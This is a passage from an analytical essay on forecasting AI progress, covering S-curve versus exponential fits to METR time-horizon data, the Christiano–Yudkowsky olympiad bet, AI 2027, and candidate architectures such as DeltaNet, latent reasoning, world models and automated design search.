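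| Growth over two years | – | 4.2-fold | 8.1-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

The base hardly improves after year 6, but the horizon still grows at least about fourfold every two years until year 8. An observer in year 8 could easily take this for exponential growth and expect it to continue. Then the second curve flattens too, and growth almost stops unless there is a third.

Ge and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified version of their model, which multiplies together any number of identical S-curves spaced evenly in time. With three curves, the product at first grows at three times the exponential rate of a single curve, then at two times, one times and zero as each curve flattens. Exponential growth in this version can only slow down, whereas METR's measured trend sped up. The fitted version can speed up because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning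 models appear.

When Ge and colleagues fitted the two-curve model to METR's data, the base curve had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 10% counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The single S-curve was fitted to the horizon itself, so it naturally does better when errors are measured on the horizon rather than its logarithm.

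METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of a slowdown and says that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Suppose two S-curves start on the same exponential path, one with a ceiling of 100 hours and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. When that exponential reaches 10 hours, the curves are at 9.1 and 9.9 hours, which are too close for any available measurement to distinguish.

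### Testing the plateau against later models

An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so the single curve should level off at around four. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it changed the tasks, and the same adjustment raises the limit to about six hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, had an estimated horizon of twice that, but the estimate's interval was so wide that this one result did not rule out the curve.

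The two-curve model takes longer to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending the 207-day doubling trend from o3 gives a time horizon of roughly eight hours on that date. By then the reasoning curve has passed its midpoint, so its multiplier can at most double, and the base curve is nearly flat. On this rough calculation, the horizon should level off below 20 hours.

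METR's tasks couldn't test such a high ceiling. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It introduced longer tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months.

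If a working week is about 40 hours, the result is at least twice the ceiling calculated above. It is also about four times what the 207-day trend predicts for Astra's release in September. METR's original trend had the right shape but was too slow, while the S-curves levelled off too early. The new tasks make comparison with earlier estimates less exact, but a change of tasks as large as January's would not close this gap.

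The update also shows that the successful forecast was narrow, since the exponential trend describes tasks whose results are easy to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

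Ge and colleagues also considered continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that a new breakthrough could sustain it, so the plateau was not a firm forecast. Allowing for breakthroughs makes the model hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any failure to a new S-curve. To use it for forecasting, they would have to say in advance what counts as a new component and when it will arrive, so predicting the trend would require predicting the next jump. Epoch AI's comparison of eight candidate curves did not include an S-curve, so it can't show whether growth will level off.

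### The olympiad bet

In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their dispute about takeoff into a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI had recently announced a theorem-proving program that solved two olympiad problems, but both men thought an AI system was unlikely to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

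Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI must be built before the contest and be able to win gold within its time limits. In earlier, less precise statements, Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano had put the chance of that at less than 4% before he looked at actual problems and medal thresholds. Christiano later said, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he wanted to settle the bet on the stricter wording, which requires the AI to be built before the contest.

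AI systems achieved gold-level scores in July 2025, so the difference between the contest and the end of the year no longer mattered. They solved every problem except the sixth, and systems achieved perfect scores in 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence. The bet drew on an existing competition for AI systems that required the program to be open source before the contest. The systems that achieved gold-level scores were not, so someone could still object to counting them. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule from the start because it could exclude a capable system.

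Yudkowsky gained one bit of credit over Christiano because he had given the event twice the probability (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). An observer who had trusted the two equally should therefore move to odds of two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits (log₂(0.92/0.84)), because both had thought a gold unlikely.

Yudkowsky forecast the date better, though he still gave it a probability far below one half. The bet is much weaker evidence about whether AI will improve abruptly. A medal requires a threshold score, so steady progress in mathematics would eventually produce one, and neither man had to predict how scores would rise before then or which method would be used.

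The result should still affect views about timing. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was closer than he thought. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Forecasts that named a cause

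Forecasts of causes have done best when the method already existed, as it did when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 is a useful test because he listed the improvements he expected, including larger models, more training on mathematics and better chains of thought. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was somewhat larger. OpenAI researchers set the record with a version of GPT-4 given further training on mathematics. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he overlooked that larger models would also be trained on more data. He also did not expect the new record-holder to need much less specialised mathematics text than Minerva (1.5 billion tokens compared with 26 billion).

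In that work, the researchers had the model write step-by-step solutions, kept those with the correct final answer and trained the model on them. This resembles a single round of the training that later produced the next jump, reasoning models. The researchers meant this step only to teach the model a format, but Steinhardt estimated that it added about 8 points. He had considered better chains of thought, but mainly for use when a model answers questions. More than a year before o1, a forecaster could have seen part of the method behind it without recognising its importance.

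Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, came closer in a 2021 story called *What 2026 looks like*. In its 2025, developers build a large pretrained transformer into a bigger system and train the whole system with reinforcement learning to act as an agent. That is close to the method behind reasoning models and coding agents, and the date is roughly right. But Kokotajlo's main example was the board game Diplomacy, so the story gave little idea of how much the method would improve AI's abilities in mathematics or programming.

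*AI 2027*, published in 2025, named AI-assisted research as the cause of the next acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that METR's estimate that the pace of research at Anthropic has roughly doubled is several months ahead of that scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR and Greenblatt had both expected less, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

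The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. This conflicts at least partly with METR's view that AI caused most of it.

Naam's main objection is that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the size of the tasks AI would be able to do. On a scale like METR's, the scenario had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. In company data, AI had an 80% success rate on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear or impossible tasks. He calculates that the scenario was more than 100 times too high.

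That comparison is too harsh, because the scenario used benchmark tasks and included a warning that real work could be very different. METR's task times are also several times longer than people who know a project well would need. But the forecast seems too high even on METR's scale, where the reported horizon at 50% success is a working week.

*AI 2027* therefore predicted the pace of research better than the abilities that were supposed to produce it. Either METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, or AI can speed up research considerably before it can complete long projects alone. Anthropic's staff described the second case when they told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) that its expected dates had moved slightly closer.

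## Proposals for the next advance, and how to test them early

If the past is a guide, researchers may well be testing the next advance already. Investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives to today's large language models. But most of the published evidence comes from small models, and a small test can rank two methods in the wrong order.

### Whether a new idea is needed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI, and explained why in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). World models are systems that learn to predict how the world behaves.

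Part of the case for world models is that people learn from little experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, with Waymo's driving software, which has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move.

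Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, he thinks nobody yet knows what makes intelligence possible. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for another route to advanced AI.

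Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that it might produce human-level AI within a year. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview with him, reports that he changed his mind because reliability in real work did not keep up with rising test scores. Tworek says laboratories design the training tasks and the tests around the same skills, so good scores show little about problems that nobody has defined in advance. He now thinks models need to keep learning after release.

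The main argument for present methods is their record. Epoch AI's index rose steadily up to June 2026, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. It adds that language models may reach human-level AI before any alternative is ready.

Some forecasts leave little time for an alternative to transformers. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Neither figure implies that transformers are enough, because AI systems that speed up research could also find a missing idea.

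Epoch AI's data give Tworek some support, because WeirdML's unusual problems were the exception to the 2024 speed-up. The cause could be a limit of the method or a lack of training on such problems.

### State-space and hybrid designs

When writing text, a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computer has to keep every earlier key and value. With 24 layers, and 1,024 numbers in each key and value, that is 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token, or 4.9 billion for 100,000 tokens.

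State-space models such as Mamba2, and a related family called linear attention, instead keep a table of fixed size. In a network with the same dimensions and eight attention operations per layer, the tables hold about 3.1 million numbers, however long the text is. A simple version of the update is

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the current token, S is the table, and aₜ sets how much of the old table remains. Multiplying the table by a key retrieves the value stored under that key. Like an LSTM, the network carries its memory forward from token to token, but this update is simple enough for a computer to process many tokens at once during training.

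The weakness is that entries with similar keys interfere. DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, reduces the problem by first checking what the table already returns for a key, then storing only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Suppose each value is a single number, and a and β equal 1. We store 10 under key A = (1, 0), then 2 under key B = (0.6, 0.8).

| Update | Table afterwards | Recall for A (should be 10) | Recall for B (should be 2) |
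|---|---|---|---|
| Add every entry | (11.2, 1.6) | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Store the correction | (7.6, −3.2) | 7.6 | 2.0 |

DeltaNet gets the latest entry right but damages the older one. Attention stores the entries separately, so it can retrieve either almost exactly. Hybrid designs such as Jamba therefore combine attention with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. If one layer in eight uses attention, a long text needs roughly an eighth of the memory it would need with attention in every layer.

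Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, trained three fixed-memory designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. Mamba2 averaged 51.4% on 14 tests, DeltaNet 51.0% and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a control for forgetting, 50.5%. The comparison includes no ordinary transformer, so it can't show whether any of the three is better than one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, a much larger hybrid from 2025 with 80 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, even though that design scored lowest of the three at the smaller size.

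The clearest advantage of these designs is that they need less compute to process long texts. That could matter a great deal for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens, but it would reduce the cost of running them before it led to a new ability.

### Reasoning in internal states

Rohan Anil, who co-founded Core Automation with Tworek, points to the transformer's limited depth. A token passes through a fixed number of layers, from a few dozen to about a hundred, before the model has to produce an output. Reasoning models get around this by writing intermediate steps, because each extra token brings another pass through the layers. But they write one token at a time, so answering hard questions is slow and expensive, as 机器之心 explains.

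Latent reasoning repeats the computation without writing anything:

hᵢ₊₁ = f(hᵢ, x)

Here x is the problem, h is a list of numbers holding the intermediate result, and f is a block of layers. Repeating a block of 4 layers 50 times gives a depth of 200 layers but needs the parameters of 4. The list can also carry more information than a token. Choosing one of 65,536 tokens conveys at most 16 bits, while a list of 1,024 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 16,384 bits.

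One drawback of internal steps is that training has to compute them in order, as in a recurrent network, whereas it can process all the tokens of a written solution at once. Another is that people can't read the steps to find a mistake.

Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, argues in an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), that there are better ways to reason than putting every step into words. Pathway tested its alternative, BDH-CQ, on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The model has only 150 million parameters. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's researchers put its running cost at as little as one-eleventh of that of a leading model from OpenAI.

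The low compute use may be due more to specialisation than to latent reasoning. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a transformer with half as many parameters that solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, with two attempts at each. Training it from scratch and generating the answers took just over four hours on one GPU. The developers had built the puzzles' two-dimensional grid into the model and trained it on altered copies of the examples. It solved only about 17% of the puzzles in the harder second version.

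Both results are company claims about one kind of puzzle. A fairer test would train a latent-reasoning model and an ordinary transformer on the same data with the same compute, then compare them on several kinds of problem at several sizes.

### Learning after deployment

Today's models can use new information in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. They can read it in the prompt, but lose it when the conversation ends. Developers can also fine-tune the parameters on it, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The DeltaNet example shows how this forgetting happens on a tiny scale. Storing 2 under key B changed the answer for key A from 10 to 7.6.

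Tworek wants to build the learning procedure into the network, so that a model can select what to keep and how to combine it with what it has already learned. DeltaNet does something like this on a small scale. Its correction is one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, on the squared error for the current token. However, the correction changes only the temporary table, which the computer clears for the next conversation.

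In August 2026, rumours spread that SSI had gone further. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes a model that apparently updates its own parameters while reading a document. The claims came from unnamed experts and a researcher's post about a model from an anonymous company, while Sutskever stayed silent. Xataka takes Nvidia's $5 billion investment in SSI as a sign of real progress, but says the company's design and training method are unknown. The investment shows confidence in the team but is weak evidence of how well the method works.

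This idea would be easier to test early than most. Researchers could teach a small model a hundred tasks in sequence and, after each one, retest it on all the earlier ones. With existing methods, the model would probably either learn slowly or forget much of what it had learned. A method that avoided both problems at several model sizes would be a serious candidate, even if its ordinary benchmark scores were no better.

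### World models

LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the exact details. For a robot, the training error could be

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The network E turns a video frame into a list of numbers. Frame x comes before an action a, frame y comes after it, and P predicts the list for y from the list for x. The model can ignore details that are hard to predict and seldom matter, such as the flicker of leaves.

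If E gave the same list for every frame, the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Training therefore needs an extra rule to prevent this collapse. Once the model works, a robot can use it to simulate several actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

The best-known test is Meta's V-JEPA 2. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Transformer reports that a robot using it moved objects on command that it had not seen before. This is decent evidence of learning from little robot data, though not from little data overall. Planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes the same approach will extend to abstract work such as planning a product launch, which goes well beyond what the robot experiment supports.

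### When scaling curves cross

Any of these ideas could look bad in a small test and still be the better method at full size. Suppose an established method has a removable loss of C^(−0.05) and a rival has one of 1.1 × C^(−0.06), where C is compute relative to the small test. The rival's loss starts 10% higher but falls slightly faster as compute grows.

| Compute relative to the small test | Established method | Rival | Rival's loss compared with the established method's |
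|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 10% higher |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 5% higher |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.3% higher |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 4% lower |

The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1.1, so C = 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that point takes almost seven years. At a million times the compute, the established method needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the rival for the same loss. In the small test, the rival needed about five times as much as the established method.

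More small tests help less than one might hope. Suppose a researcher measures both methods at 1 and 100 units of compute and finds that the rival's deficit shrinks from 10% to 5%. The rival would then be expected to catch up at about 14,000 units, but a 1% error in the second comparison would change that estimate to 2,500 or 190,000.

The loss that no model can remove makes this worse. If it is 1.9, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, and the removable part is 1, then a 1% error in the total loss is about a 3% error in the removable part, which is enough to make the estimated crossing point almost meaningless.

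### How researchers compare methods across scales

Laboratories publish few of their internal comparisons, but OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments show how researchers extend a curve fitted to smaller runs to larger ones. To compare two methods fairly, researchers also need to tune each one separately at every size and repeat some runs with different random seeds. They can then check the extrapolation by leaving the largest run out of the fit and comparing its result with the curve's prediction.

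It is useful to measure the compute-equivalent gain at each model size, because the gain grew with size for the transformer but shrinks for some methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten rules for adjusting a network's parameters. The best newer rules trained a model with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Many earlier claims of larger gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. The ranking of two rules could also reverse late in training as the learning rate fell, so a test stopped early to save compute could favor the worse rule.

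Researchers can test some changes at a useful size with less compute by inserting them into an existing model. The newsletter article *Self-Improvement* describes "byteification", a method that converts a trained model from reading tokens to reading individual bytes. The conversion takes 49.1 billion tokens of extra training, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. A converted model with 7 billion parameters scored 16.5 points higher on science and mathematics than the previous byte-level model. This shows progress among byte-level models, but it doesn't show that bytes are better than tokens. Testing a change this way also works only if the new design can reuse most of the old model's parameters.

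### Predicting which idea will work

If experiments are expensive, it would help to know in advance which ideas are worth testing. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether people or language models can predict this. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method did better on most of the benchmarks.

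They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for papers published before June 2024. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than that. For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs about language models. Five people voted on each pair, spending about nine minutes each.

| Test | Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 pairs | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 77% |
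| 45 pairs on language models | The same system | 64.4% |
| 45 pairs on language models | Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| 45 pairs on language models | Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | The same system | 63.6% |

The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right, no better than a coin toss, and the system got 29. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the system. The unpublished pairs are the most realistic test, because no description of them was online and researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The system got 21 of those 33 pairs right, which is also compatible with guessing.

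The large test is stronger evidence that the system learned something. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models did little or no better. Wen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, such as a preference for longer or more mathematical descriptions. Across 289 possible shortcuts, the system averaged 81% accuracy when the shortcut favored the winner and 69% when it didn't. This suggests that it relied on shortcuts somewhat, but was often right without them.

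Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, which then picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test ideas in this main test came from the same years, so a model could learn which techniques succeeded in that period, which is easier than predicting the future. Mule and colleagues therefore added a test on papers from 2024 onwards in other fields and another on pairs collected by Wen's group, and they report that the skill carried over.

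This level of accuracy could save a laboratory a lot of work. Suppose one idea in a hundred is worth pursuing, and a system judges each idea correctly 77% of the time. Of 100 ideas, it would approve about 24, with a 77% chance that the good one is among them. Each approved idea would still have only about a 3% chance of being the good one.

Neither study examined how large the winner's advantage was or whether it would grow with compute. In 2017, a system trained on past papers might well have rated the transformer a good translation model. To identify the transformer as a jump, the system would have needed to predict results at scales no one had tried.

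### Automated search for designs

Another approach is to run many more experiments. Xu and colleagues built ASI-Arch, in which language models propose a change to DeltaNet, write the code, train the network and analyse the results before proposing the next change. People gave the system a summary of about 100 papers. The search took 1,773 experiments, and the most promising designs went on to larger tests. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter per token.

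| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute per design (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,350 of 1,773 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 105 of about 150 beat existing designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 of 5 beat Mamba2 |

Testing in stages reduces the risk of choosing a design because of a lucky score. If 1,773 equally good designs had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer would appear about 3.4 points better than average. Retesting it would usually remove most of that lead.

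In the final test, the best design scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet. The best design combines several routes through the network, some for nearby words and some for distant ones, and lets each open or close independently instead of making them compete. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.29 on new ones, so some of the improvement was probably specific to the tests used in the search.

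Even the gain of 0.97 points is hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which lowered its overall average by almost half a point. Without BoolQ, the finalist that lost to Mamba2 would have tied with it. The new designs also needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory as DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so part of their advantage would disappear if all the models trained for the same time.

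Critics objected most to the claims in the paper's first version, which compared the search to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo and announced a scaling law for scientific discovery. The forum post *asi arch does this hold up* calls the system useful but points out that the "law" was a straight line on one chart. The line shows the number of designs that beat a baseline, so it could keep rising even if the best design stopped improving.

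The post also objects that a language model's opinion counted toward each design's score. Xu and colleagues gave that opinion a weight of one third, and told the language model to treat Gated DeltaNet as a 10 out of 10 and DeltaNet as a 5. Gated DeltaNet then did worse in the final test. The objection is a good reason to doubt how designs were ranked during the search, but the final results are ordinary test scores that don't depend on the language model's opinion.

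A simpler experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, produced a similarly modest gain. He had a coding agent run 700 experiments in two days on a 630-line training program. It found 20 improvements, which made training a larger model 11% more efficient, according to Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI*. Critics replied that companies had automated such tuning for years. Karpathy answered that the older systems could not write code, learn from earlier attempts or look up ideas. Reducing the compute needed 20-fold, the low end of the estimates for the transformer, would take about 29 successive gains of 11%.

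Automated search is well suited to finding such gains because a computer can score each one quickly. Finding a new kind of design is harder. A language model classified only 10% of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs as original, and only 6.6% of those in the best 105 designs, which mostly recombined known parts. The first filter also removed every design that failed to beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, so it would have removed the rival in the crossing-curves example.
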